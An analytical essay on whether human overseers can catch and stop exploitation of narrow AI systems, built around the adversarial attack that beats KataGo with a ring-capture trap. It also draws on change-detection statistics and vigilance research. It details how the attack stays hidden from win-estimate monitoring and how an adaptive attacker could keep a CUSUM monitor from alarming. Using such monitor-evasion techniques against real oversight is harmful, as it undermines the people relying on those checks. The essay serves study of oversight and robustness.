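# Can human overseers detect and stop the exploitation of a narrow AI system in time?

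## What exploiting a narrow AI system means, and what its overseers must do

KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, is stronger than any human professional on even terms, but a person can learn a trick that beats it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found the trick by training a second program to beat KataGo. One of them, the strong amateur Kellin Pelrine, then won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*.

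KataGo is a narrow AI system, meaning one built for a single bounded task. Programs that score card payments for fraud, filter spam or quote prices on an exchange are also narrow. Such a system can be far better than people at its task, but often a human overseer still watches it in use and can overrule, stop or change it. The question is whether the overseer can do any of these in time once an opponent has found a weakness.

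### Exploits, errors and stronger players

An exploit is a repeatable way to make a system fail by steering it into situations it misjudges, rather than by being better at the task overall.

An exploit differs from an ordinary error in that someone steers the system into it. When a fraud filter blocks a traveler's hotel bill, the error is ordinary because nobody arranged it, and its frequency depends on how often such bills turn up. An opponent can cause an error repeatedly, however rare the triggering input normally is. Suppose a filter misjudges one kind of purchase that makes up one in 100,000 normal payments. A test on a million past payments would contain about ten of them, so the filter would pass with an excellent score, but a thief who knows about the gap can submit only that kind of purchase.

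Wang and colleagues describe this as the difference between average-case and worst-case performance, and KataGo's history suggests that the gap can be large. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. So a long record of good performance in ordinary use is rather weak evidence that a system cannot be exploited.

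Losing to a stronger player is also different from being exploited. Wang and colleagues had to rule it out, since a program that played better Go than KataGo would have revealed little about hidden weaknesses. They tested for a loop in the results and found one. The attacking program beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacking program. Such a loop, known as non-transitivity and familiar from rock-paper-scissors, could not exist if a single scale of skill decided all these games.

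In Seoul in July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost his first game to KataGo and won the next two (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). In the second game he had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). He chose a large opening pattern that left KataGo less space to catch up, and won by four and a half points. Shin won by playing good Go with a handicap, so an overseer would have found nothing to repair. Pelrine, a much weaker player, instead gave a KataGo bot a head start of nine stones and still beat it, though a professional given nine stones would expect to beat any human or machine.

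The loop test is hard to apply outside games, because nobody ranks thieves and fraud filters on a common scale. A rougher test is whether the advantage would survive a change to the system. If a trading firm profits from a rival's quotes and the rival rewrites its software, the firm should keep profiting if it forecasts prices better, but not if it had only found a quirk in how the software set those quotes, at least until it finds another.

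### Why a fixed system invites exploitation

Wang and colleagues assumed that the victim had a fixed policy, meaning that the trained network keeps responding in the same way, which they say is common for deployed models. They also assumed that the attacker could run a copy and see the network's output for any position, but not its internal weights. Under those conditions, an opponent can fail an almost unlimited number of times. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board* reports over a million trial games. A human champion would presumably have grown suspicious within the first dozen, but a fixed network doesn't adapt between games. The attacking program also used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

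Training does remove the easy weaknesses. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and Wang and colleagues expect self-play to find and correct any exploit that is simple to discover. What remains takes a dedicated search, which means that the opponent's main cost comes at the start and each later use is cheap. If the search costs C, and each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability q for a gain of g, then the opponent comes out ahead when

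N(qg − c) > C,

where N is the number of attempts the opponent can make before somebody repairs the system. Slow repair raises N, and with it the number of searches worth undertaking. Similar systems elsewhere raise it too. People have used the KataGo trick against several other Go programs, and Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could learn an exploit on an open-source system and carry it over to a closed one.

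Repairing the system may not end the exploitation, because many opponents adapt their tactics to the system's behavior and defenses. A spammer whose messages stop arriving, for example, rewrites them. Such opponents use each of the overseer's countermeasures to work out what to try next.

### The overseer's five steps

Against such an opponent the overseer has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do, intervene, and repair the system.

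To notice an attack, overseers must distinguish it from normal operation. The system's own confidence is a poor guide, because an exploit works by creating situations that the system misjudges. Overseers must then diagnose the cause, since a run of losses can have several. If the cause is bad luck, it may be right to leave the system alone, and if it is a stronger competitor, the system needs to be improved. An exploit is more urgent than either because whoever found it can use it again immediately.

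Deciding to intervene is harder than it looks from outside, because stopping a system that is usually right can block customers, miss trades, or lead to a worse Go move than the program would have played. The overseer has to risk these losses on incomplete evidence, and often against the recommendation of a system with a better record than their own. They can then override the system, replacing one of its decisions with a human decision, or halt the whole operation. Either takes additional time, especially if the person who spotted the trouble lacks the authority to act on it. Repair is a lasting change, through a new rule or retraining, that is meant to stop the exploit from working again.

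The first four steps have to fit inside the window, which is the time between the first visible sign of an exploit and the last moment at which intervention still prevents the loss. Writing W for the window, the condition is

t(notice) + t(diagnose) + t(decide) + t(intervene) < W.

The left-hand side is the overseer's response time. It is the sum of the four terms, so a fast alarm achieves little if the overseer then waits until a morning meeting to decide.

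The window for stopping an exploit opens at the first visible sign, so its length depends partly on the overseer's instruments. A better display or a second system running checks can make a sign visible earlier, which gives overseers more time without requiring them to work faster. If the first visible sign is the loss itself, they have no time to prevent it.

In a game of Go, one captured group of stones can settle the result. In trading and fraud, losses accumulate, so the "last moment" depends on how much the firm can absorb. If it can absorb at most L and loses money at a rate r, then W is roughly L/r. Assuming the first sign appears as the losses begin, a firm that can absorb $1 million has 20 minutes from that sign if it loses $50,000 a minute, and one minute if it loses $1 million a minute.

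An overseer whose average response time is well below the average window may still miss the attacks that matter. Both times vary from one attack to the next, and an opponent who can choose when to attack will tend to pick a time when the overseers are slow, such as a holiday weekend.

### Two clocks

The inequality leaves out repair because repair happens on a different timescale from intervention, which has to happen within a single game, trade or payment. Shin's second game lasted four hours and 50 minutes and nearly 300 moves, or about a minute a move, so a person supervising KataGo at that pace could have looked at every position before the next move. By contrast, an automated trade may be complete before anyone has seen it.

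Overseers repair the system between one attack and the next, which can take months. KataGo's developers began training it on positions from the exploit in mid-December 2022. Wang and colleagues tested a network from May 2023 and found that their original attacker almost never beat it at the low search settings they tried. They then trained the attacker further, and it began to win again.

An overseer can be late on one clock and in time on the other. A bank that misses the first fraudulent payment but closes the gap that afternoon suffers a small loss. If its staff instead catch each fraudulent payment by hand and never repair the filter, the bank is more fragile than it appears from its figures, because the opponent keeps practicing and the staff have to succeed every time. The intervention clock restarts with every attempt until the repair is in place. Overseers who cannot repair the system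 quickly must either keep catching attacks one by one or take it out of use.

### The dispute over human supervision

Whether people can do this work matters beyond Go and payments, because two well-known arguments about advanced AI lean on it.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a future in which highly capable AI consists of many services, each doing a bounded task under human direction. Drexler's main argument is that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people can benefit from its competence without giving up the choice. Drexler adds that oversight is part of the product's value, since its purpose is to get people what they want. Drexler's later restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, keeps the same structure, in which competing AI systems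 propose plans, people choose among them with AI advice, specialized systems carry out bounded pieces, and monitoring leads to revision.

Drexler makes an exception for tasks that depend on speed, such as missile guidance and financial trading, where faster and better decisions will tend to favor direct AI control. Strategic choices leave people time to think. Drexler also distinguishes participation, in which people act inside a process and may delay it, from guidance, which sets its objectives, and monitoring, which watches it so that someone can intervene. Guidance and monitoring need not slow the process. But Drexler drew this distinction for basic AI research and treated applications as a separate problem. Once a system is trading or approving payments, monitoring prevents a loss only if it leads to an intervention in time, and intervening puts the monitor back inside the process. To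 strengthen oversight, Drexler proposes having other AI systems watch plans and actions, and either warn people or intervene themselves. Intervention by AI systems may well be fast enough, but it would no longer be a person who intervenes.

The later essay counts it as an advantage of a "frozen" model that it is stable and does its work without modifying itself. This stability makes the system's future behavior easier to predict, both for an overseer and for an opponent trying to exploit it.

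Katja Grace (2022) makes a more modest claim in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence. People's tools keep improving, so an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal on its own, should be compared with a person using equally advanced AI as a tool. The gap between them may be small for large, important tasks. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head has an edge when shopping for groceries, but anyone can get out a calculator for a big financial decision. If the gap is small, there is less pressure to hand control to agents, and any loss of human control happens more slowly and is easier to counter. Grace allows that agents may keep substantial advantages in rapid interactions and fast-changing strategic situations.

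That comparison concerns capability, and it gets more complicated when an opponent can exploit the tool. A person who works with an exploitable tool inherits its blind spots, except for those the person notices. Grace's argument therefore applies to contested settings only if the person on the team notices the tool's blind spots.

Critics doubt that keeping people in the loop helps. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues, citing human-computer chess among its evidence, that people are too slow and, as their own skills fade, end up "correcting less than they screw up". A commenter in the forum thread *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* thought that Branwen's forecast was winning, because developers were rushing to turn generative models into agents. That rush is evidence about what the market rewards, but not about whether an overseer who stayed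 in place would catch exploits that an unsupervised agent would miss.

Drexler and Grace both concede that the machine has an advantage in the fastest decisions. The disagreement is about slower decisions, where an overseer has minutes or weeks, and whether a person can recognize a mistake in a system that is usually right when the person is wrong.

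## The KataGo exploit and what people could see in it

The record of a Go game includes every move, so anyone can review one of KataGo's defeats and ask when an observer could have noticed the danger and stepped in. Readers need to know only a few of the game's rules to follow such a record.

### Groups, liberties and capture

In Go, two players, one with black stones and one with white, take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but the opponent can capture them. At the end, each player counts the points they occupy or have surrounded, White adds a few points for moving second, and the higher total wins.

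Stones in Go are captured when they run out of liberties, which are the empty points next to them along the grid's lines. A lone stone away from the edge has four. Neighboring stones of one color form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board, so a player can lose forty stones and the area they occupied in a single move.

Large groups usually survive because they enclose empty points, called eyes. The opponent can play inside an eye only if that move fills the group's last liberty and captures it. A group with two separate eyes is therefore permanently safe, and players call it alive. They call a group dead if it cannot escape capture, and they tend to leave dead stones on the board, since removing them takes moves and gains little.

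When two groups have surrounded each other and neither has two eyes, the one with more liberties usually wins the race to capture. Beginners learn to count liberties early, but KataGo's network seems to have trouble counting them when its own stones form a large ring.

### How the attacking program learned

Wang and colleagues trained their attacking program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker started from random weights and learned only from its own side of each game, because they wanted it to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

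The researchers trained the program against a series of increasingly strong opponents, because it would have learned slowly if it had lost every game. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. Once it reached the strongest version, the researchers made KataGo stronger still by repeatedly raising the number of visits, which is the number of positions KataGo searches before each move.

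The first attack the researchers found was a rather technical trick that lured KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early. This ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer play. The researchers wrote a rule that forbade such passes, and the attacker then lost every game. They looked for a new attack on the patched program and found a different one, which they call cyclic because it targets a ring of stones. Training this second attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and a version trained with roughly half of that won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

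Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits per move is much stronger than the best human players. The finished attacker beat it at that setting in 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. A sample that small is compatible with a true win rate of about 58% to 84%, but even 58% is remarkable for a program that used only 600 visits per move. Longer search therefore helps KataGo, but it is hardly a practical defense, because 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

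### A trap that looks like bad play

Wang and colleagues analyze in detail one of these games, played against the patched KataGo at 1,600 visits. The attacker opened poorly. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10, and a strong human playing KataGo's side would also have held a large advantage.

On move 20 the attacker began building, in one quarter of the board, a small group that was dead by ordinary judgment. Elsewhere it played close to the edges and left the center to KataGo. KataGo's stones enclosed the small group and eventually connected in a ring around it.

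On move 74 the attacker began to surround the ring in turn, using stones that most players would have considered lost. This took more than 100 moves. Wang and colleagues suspect that the attacker's habit of giving away the center helps, because KataGo becomes so strong there that leaving several nearby moves unanswered seems safe. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with straightforward moves that, in their judgment, even someone who had played for a few months might have found. Move 189 removed the last way to save it. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo had no chance of recovering.

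The result depends almost entirely on that one capture. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows ten sample games at 4,096 visits. The attacker won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. When the capture fails, the attacker has given away most of the board for nothing. The score stays heavily in KataGo's favor until KataGo loses the ring, so an overseer cannot expect a gradual decline as a warning.

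From outside, the attack looks like a weak player losing badly. Someone who checked the game at move 100 would have seen KataGo far ahead of a seemingly inept opponent, and would probably have moved on. KataGo's own moves would not have revealed much either. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the attack, compares KataGo's replies during the encirclement to the small, slightly slack moves that strong programs play when they are comfortably ahead. For a long time, an observer would have had trouble telling whether KataGo was ignoring a threat or playing slackly because it was winning.

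### Why the ring matters

David Wu, KataGo's creator, offered an explanation in the comments under that post. In a network like KataGo's, each point on the board sends information only to its neighbors, one step per layer. A natural way to count a group's liberties is therefore to pass running totals along the chain of stones. This gives the right count for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can keep circulating, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times and rates the group as far safer than it is.

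Wu gave the broad outline of this account a probability of more than 70%. Wu also estimated that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason appear in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games. In professional play, a notable case occurs only every few years, and Go commentators tend to report it. Self-play therefore did little to teach the network a better way of counting.

The evidence that rings cause the misjudgment is stronger than the evidence about why they do. Wu reported that across many positions the misjudgment went away after an edit that broke the ring, even when the rest of the fight was unchanged. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then built a strong Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. A cyclic attack beat that program too, so the neighbor-to-neighbor design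 cannot fully explain the misjudgment.

One of their test positions shows how narrow the fault is. Black was winning on a small board, but their program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone, which broke the ring, the program's estimate fell to 1.7%. Black was still winning, and a Go player would hardly tell the two positions apart.

### What KataGo's win estimate showed

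Go players who study their games with KataGo follow its estimate of each side's chance of winning, and an overseer would presumably watch the same number. In the games KataGo lost to the cyclic attack, it typically put its own chance above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the attacker captured the ring. In some games it swung wildly before settling on a loss, which would at least have drawn an overseer's attention.

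For much of the game described above, though, the 99% estimate was defensible. KataGo could have saved the ring at any point before move 189 and won by a huge margin, so a perfect player who took over its stones at move 150 would have been certain to win. The estimate was wrong about how KataGo would play from there, and it became wrong about the position itself only once the ring could no longer be saved.

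If the overseer had distrusted KataGo and checked who was ahead with a flawless second program, that program would also have shown KataGo ahead until KataGo's last chance to avoid losing had gone. To get a warning before then, the overseer would have had to ask something more specific, such as whether any of KataGo's large groups could die and whether its next move dealt with the threat.

A deeper search would have helped KataGo in some games. Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, each at the last moment when the right move would still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of them. But those games were against an earlier, less trained attacker. In five such positions from games lost at a million visits, KataGo chose a losing move every time, even with a billion visits. An uneasy overseer who ordered a deeper search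 in those five positions would have received a confident wrong answer and might well have been reassured by it.

### The window in moves and minutes

Kellin Pelrine's published win over KataGo at 100,000 visits roughly shows how much time an overseer would have to detect and stop the exploit. Pelrine had set up the inner group by move 36, and by move 95 had arranged the stones so that KataGo's best move was to fill in the missing part of the ring. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and by move 210 KataGo could no longer save it and resigned.

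If the finished encirclement counts as the first clear sign, the window lasted at most 88 moves. Wang and colleagues say only that the stones were beyond rescue by move 210, so the last chance to save them may have come earlier. They mark the same stages in three more of Pelrine's wins, one over Leela Zero (another open-source program) and two over JBXKata005 (a KataGo bot on the online server KGS).

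| Opponent | Inner group or ring taking shape | Ring surrounded | Lost by | Longest window | At 30 seconds a move | At 0.1 seconds a move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | move 36 | move 122 | move 210 | 88 moves | 44 minutes | 8.8 seconds |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | move 61 | move 156 | move 199 | 43 moves | 21.5 minutes | 4.3 seconds |
| JBXKata005 | move 41 | move 133 | move 189 | 56 moves | 28 minutes | 5.6 seconds |
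| JBXKata005, nine-stone head start | move 38 | move 141 | move 227 | 86 moves | 43 minutes | 8.6 seconds |

At 30 seconds a move, the 88 moves take 44 minutes, which gives an overseer plenty of time to study the board, ask a stronger player for a second opinion, and still overrule KataGo. At a tenth of a second a move, the trap and the remedy are the same, but the moves pass in about nine seconds, which is barely enough time to take in the position.

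The chance to intervene also ends earlier than an overseer might assume. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 of the attacker's wins from each of two settings, found the last move at which KataGo could still have won, and counted the moves from there to the quickest possible capture. The average was 6.4 moves in the low-search games (about three minutes at 30 seconds a move) and 8.4 moves in the games at 10 million visits (about four minutes). In six of the low-search games, the gap was only three moves. KataGo's win estimate often fell one move before the capture, so an alarm tied to it would usually have gone off too late to save the game.

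The longer gap at 10 million visits makes sense because a deeper search finds any trap that closes just before the capture. To beat it, an attacker has to make the capture unavoidable more moves in advance, so the stronger the program is, the earlier a person has to see the danger.

How long an overseer had to intervene depended on what they knew. Someone who had learned that rings are dangerous could have taken the nearly complete ring at move 95 as the first sign, leaving up to 115 moves, or almost an hour at 30 seconds each. An overseer unaware of the problem might have noticed nothing until the ring was visibly short of liberties, perhaps with a handful of moves left.

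A human override lasting a move or two would probably have been enough to stop the attack, if it came at the right moment. Wang and colleagues looked at ten games that the attacker lost. In six of them, KataGo saved its encircled ring of stones by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting the ring to another group, often with moves it might have played anyway to wrap up a won game. In the other four, the attacker missed a chance to capture the ring. Once the ring was safe, KataGo's lead elsewhere decided the game.

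### People who learned the trick

Pelrine, a very strong amateur, learned the attack by studying the attacking program's games. According to the forum post, Pelrine is about sixth dan, which is near the top of the amateur scale and comparable to an international master in chess. Ordinary readers who hope to beat KataGo probably can't, according to the same post.

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest bot available on KGS. According to *Human games*, another page of the researchers' website, the attack also worked in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win despite losing the ring. Pelrine also won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

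The attacking program, which had trained only against KataGo, won just 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero. That figure is not strictly comparable with its win rate against KataGo because the settings differed, with Leela Zero searching up to 40,000 visits a move. Still, Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Pelrine seems to have understood the idea behind the attack and could adapt it to an unfamiliar opponent, which the program could seldom do. Other players have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

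If people can learn to carry out the trick, they can presumably learn to recognize it. Defending is also much easier than attacking. Pelrine had to build the trap, keep it hidden from the search and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game, while a defender only has to notice the ring and make a simple move. But unlike an overseer, Pelrine knew from the first move that there would be an attack.

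Wang and colleagues also report that the attacking program is weak against people. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points with one color and 65.5 with the other. The researchers then put it on the Go server KGS for a month under the name Adversary0. It played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

However, the program predicted its human opponents' moves as if it were playing KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped it much, because the attack often fails even against other versions of KataGo.

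These novice wins do not prove that a beginner could have protected KataGo. The attacking program plays badly in general, so a novice can beat it by ordinary means and may never notice the trap. Novices also make many needless defensive moves, which can save their groups by accident. Wang and colleagues suspect that this also happened with an early, weak version of KataGo, which the attacker beat less often as its training went on. They think this version played safe very often but did not judge the dangerous positions any better. A person who survives in this way would be of little use as an overseer, because they could not say which of KataGo's moves needed changing.

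### The person who knows what to play

Tseng and colleagues offer a definition closer to the overseer's problem. They call a system human-robust if its opponents cannot push it into game-losing blunders that a human would not make. More precisely, they imagine an all-knowing observer who watches the system and can hand some of its decisions to a person at any point. The system is human-robust in a given environment if the observer cannot find a point at which the person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally produce a substantially better outcome.

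The person needs only ordinary skill, a standard the researchers borrow from patent law, so a genius who could rescue the system does not count against it. Requiring consistency excludes lucky guesses, and requiring intention excludes a beginner who rushes to capture stones that are already dead and happens to remove the ones the attacker needed. In Go, the environment is the set of opponents that someone could train with reasonable computing power and access to a copy of the program.

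None of the Go programs that Tseng and colleagues tested meets this standard, including versions of KataGo retrained on cyclic positions. The researchers say an amateur can find the right defense "virtually 100% of the time". They infer this from the cyclic attacks they show, in each of which the defender can capture the attacker's small group inside the ring before the ring falls. The inner group has few liberties and no way to defend itself, so the capture is not hard to find. They add that it is easy to teach novices how to defend.

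I would not expect many Go players to dispute that.

 

However, the definition leaves the hardest part of an overseer's job to the all-knowing observer, who notices that the position is dangerous and works out that KataGo is about to get it wrong. The person then only has to choose a move.

### The person who has to know when

Tseng and colleagues acknowledge this. People who had to choose the moment without hindsight, they explain, would have to either anticipate the system's failures, which they call unrealistic in many cases, or play better than the system throughout. Nobody plays better than KataGo throughout. People with hindsight would know more than they should about how to fix the mistake. The observer is a compromise that makes the definition a fair test of the program, and Tseng and colleagues do not present it as a description of human supervision.

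In a hypothetical game, KataGo makes 150 moves, and the amateur supervising it would have played differently on 60 of them. KataGo is right about almost all of those 60. If the amateur overrules KataGo every time they disagree, the play drops to roughly an amateur's level. If one of the 60 moves is a fatal mistake and the amateur overrules one at random, the chance of catching the mistake is one in 60. The amateur may know how to save the ring and still let it be captured, having learned from the other 59 disagreements to trust the program.

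Even people who review the games afterward can misread them. The Go player who wrote the forum post was shocked to see KataGo lose from positions that a weak player could easily have won. Yet this player had at first wrongly assumed that the attacking program was strong at Go in general and that no human could repeat what it did. An overseer who overestimated the program in the same way during a game would have attributed the loss to a better opponent and seen no reason to look for a flaw in KataGo.

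KataGo's history partly supports the same conclusion. Years of public use had not exposed the weakness, and Wang and colleagues learned of it only after their attacking program had found it, even though Pelrine, a strong player, was on the team. This is weaker evidence about whether people would notice an attack in progress, because dangerous rings are so rare in normal games that hardly anyone had had a chance to try.

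An overseer who already knows about rings has a much better chance of catching the attack in time. If Wu's estimate is right, a person who looked closely at every game with a large, unsettled ring would get at most about one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary games. If ten attacks were mixed in with those 1,000 games, there would be at most about 11 alarms. Ten would be real, and each of those would come while KataGo could still save its stones. The overseer would only need to recognize one pattern and know the reply, even if KataGo were the better player.

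That knowledge helps an overseer recognize only the trick it describes. Tseng and colleagues later found an attack on KataGo that involves no ring, and a person watching for rings would have missed it. Such knowledge also comes late. In KataGo's case, a program found the exploit first and people learned it from the program's games, so nobody could have told an overseer what to look for before then.

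Wang and colleagues report no experiment in which a person could overrule KataGo during an attack, so the case for human oversight here is inferred from the games. A direct test would not be hard to set up. Amateurs of known strength could supervise a mixture of ordinary games and attacks, played at several speeds, without knowing which was which and with only some of them warned about rings. The experimenters would have to count both the games the overseers saved and those they lost by overruling good moves. An overseer who rescued every ring but spoiled a tenth of the ordinary games would make KataGo lose more games overall unless attacks were fairly common.

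## How quickly exploitation can be noticed

When an opponent exploits a system, the system starts losing games or money it used to win. An overseer can notice this without being skilled at the task, since someone who can't play Go can still count KataGo's losses. But even a good system sometimes loses, so the overseer has to decide how many losses suggest exploitation.

### Counting losses

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. Results follow one pattern until some unknown moment and another afterward, and a monitor should sound an alarm soon after the change without sounding too many false alarms before it. The standard method, which goes back to E. S. Page in the 1950s, keeps a running score called CUSUM (cumulative sum). *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) describes a version in which the monitor updates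 the score after each result. It divides how likely that result would be after the change by how likely it would be before, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to the score. If the score drops below zero, the monitor resets it to zero, so a long run of good results cannot push the score so low that it hides a later change. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold.

Gary Lorden worked out in 1971 how long the best possible monitor takes. When false alarms are rare, the average delay, measured for the least favorable moment at which the change could come, is roughly

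delay ≈ ln(γ) / D.

Here γ is the average number of observations between false alarms, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the exploited results from the normal ones. For a system whose win rate changes from p to q,

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a paper on language models, interprets D in the formula as the average evidence each observation supplies after the change, and ln(γ) as the evidence the monitor must collect before it can sound an alarm.

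Suppose the overseer accepts one false alarm per 100,000 observations, so that ln(γ) is about 11.5. If a Go program wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against an attacker, D is 4.33 and the delay is about three games. Each loss adds 4.57 to the score, so three in a row cross the threshold. Two losses are not enough, because a program that loses 1% of its games will lose two in a row by chance about once in 10,000 games.

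Suppose a trading program normally makes money on 52% of its trades and an opponent pushes this down to 50%. D falls to 0.0008, and the delay rises to about 14,400 trades. Each losing trade adds 0.041 to the score and each winning trade subtracts 0.039, so the two nearly cancel. A program that trades once a second makes that many trades in four hours, but one that makes 50 trades a day needs 288 trading days.

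The formula overstates the delay for such faint changes because it becomes accurate only as γ grows very large. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) explains that a threshold of ln(γ) is enough to keep false alarms at least γ observations apart on average. Here, that threshold would keep them much further apart than the overseer asked for. Under a standard approximation that treats the score as moving continuously, a lower threshold that produces one false alarm per 100,000 trades would give a delay of about 4,300 trades. The table compares the two thresholds for a program that wins or loses $100 on each trade.

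| Share of winning trades | Delay, threshold of ln(γ) | Average loss by then | Delay, lower threshold | Average loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls from 52% to 42% | 570 trades | $11,500 | 330 trades | $6,600 |
| falls from 52% to 50% | 14,400 trades | $57,500 | 4,300 trades | $17,300 |
| falls from 52% to 51% | 57,500 trades | $115,000 | 11,100 trades | $22,200 |

In these examples, the gentler exploit takes less per trade but more in total before the alarm sounds. Halving a small shift halves the loss on each trade, but each trade then provides only about a quarter as much evidence. A better analyst looking at the same results would not help much, because George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is optimal for Lorden's version of the problem. A small, steady exploit can therefore go undetected for a long time by anyone or anything that monitors only results, whether human or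 machine.

These calculations also assume that the overseer knows in advance what the exploited results will look like. An adaptive attacker could beat the Go program once and then deliberately lose two games, over and over. This would lower the program's win rate from 99% to 67%, but a monitor tuned to a 3% win rate would never raise an alarm, because its score would rise by 4.57 after each of the program's losses and return to zero after its next two wins. A second monitor tuned to a 67% win rate would catch the attacker after about 13 games. Overseers can run several monitors at once, but this produces more false alarms.

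Even the three-game alarm comes after three defeats, so it can protect only the fourth game onward. That is good enough if the overseer can accept three losses. If a single game or trade matters, the overseer needs a warning before the result, which traditionally comes from a person watching the game or trade as it happens.

### Watching a system that seldom fails

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge doubted that people could effectively monitor automated systems. She was writing mainly about process plants such as chemical works, where companies install automatic control because it works better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. And if the company bought the computer because human judgment was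 not good enough, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the operator's answer when the two disagree. Bainbridge calls this monitoring an "impossible task" and thinks operators can at most judge, at some more general level, whether the computer's decisions are acceptable.

The KataGo exploit is a partial exception, because an amateur can find the right move in the few positions that matter. In this case, Bainbridge's argument applies more to identifying the bad decision than to correcting it.

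Bainbridge also cited Norman Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. KataGo's win estimate was similarly misleading, staying above 99% for most of the games it lost.

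Later experiments support the worry about attention, but only under some conditions. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), participants supervised an automated system for 30 minutes, during which it failed once. More of them caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. This held for people with a simple task and people with several complex tasks, but people with one complex task did equally well early and late. In a 1993 study, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation that was constantly reliable with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people supervising the constantly reliable automation were substantially worse at detecting failures, which the researchers attributed to complacency. When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently with both kinds of automation.

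So half an hour is not a fixed limit, and the overseer's other duties seem to matter a great deal. A Go player absorbed in one of KataGo's games is probably a much better monitor than an employee who watches five bots while answering email. But nobody had disguised the failures in these experiments. An opponent who exploits a system has good reason to make the attack look normal, so even an attentive overseer may not recognize it.

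People also miss what they are looking for far more often when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 in a visual search experiment, in which people look through a picture for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, and report whether it is there. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when these appear in at most 10% of the pictures. Training does not remove the effect. Researchers have also found it in radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

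The effect can be much larger for targets that hardly ever appear. Players of a baggage-screening game searched for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If David Wu is right that dangerous rings appear in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary Go games, they are about as rare as the items that players usually missed. The 27% figure does not apply directly to Go, because a suitcase passes quickly while a surrounded ring stays on the board for dozens of moves. Still, an overseer who has watched hundreds of games without seeing a dangerous ring may well have stopped looking for one.

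Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* attributes the misses partly to people becoming more reluctant to report a target, which reduces both correct and false reports, and partly to people looking at fewer objects before giving up. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, put more weight on lapses of attention. They tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of the searches.

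Whatever its cause, the problem is hard to fix. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and having two people search together. The only one that helped was mixing in bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms. The failure of paired searching suggests that adding a second overseer may not solve the problem.

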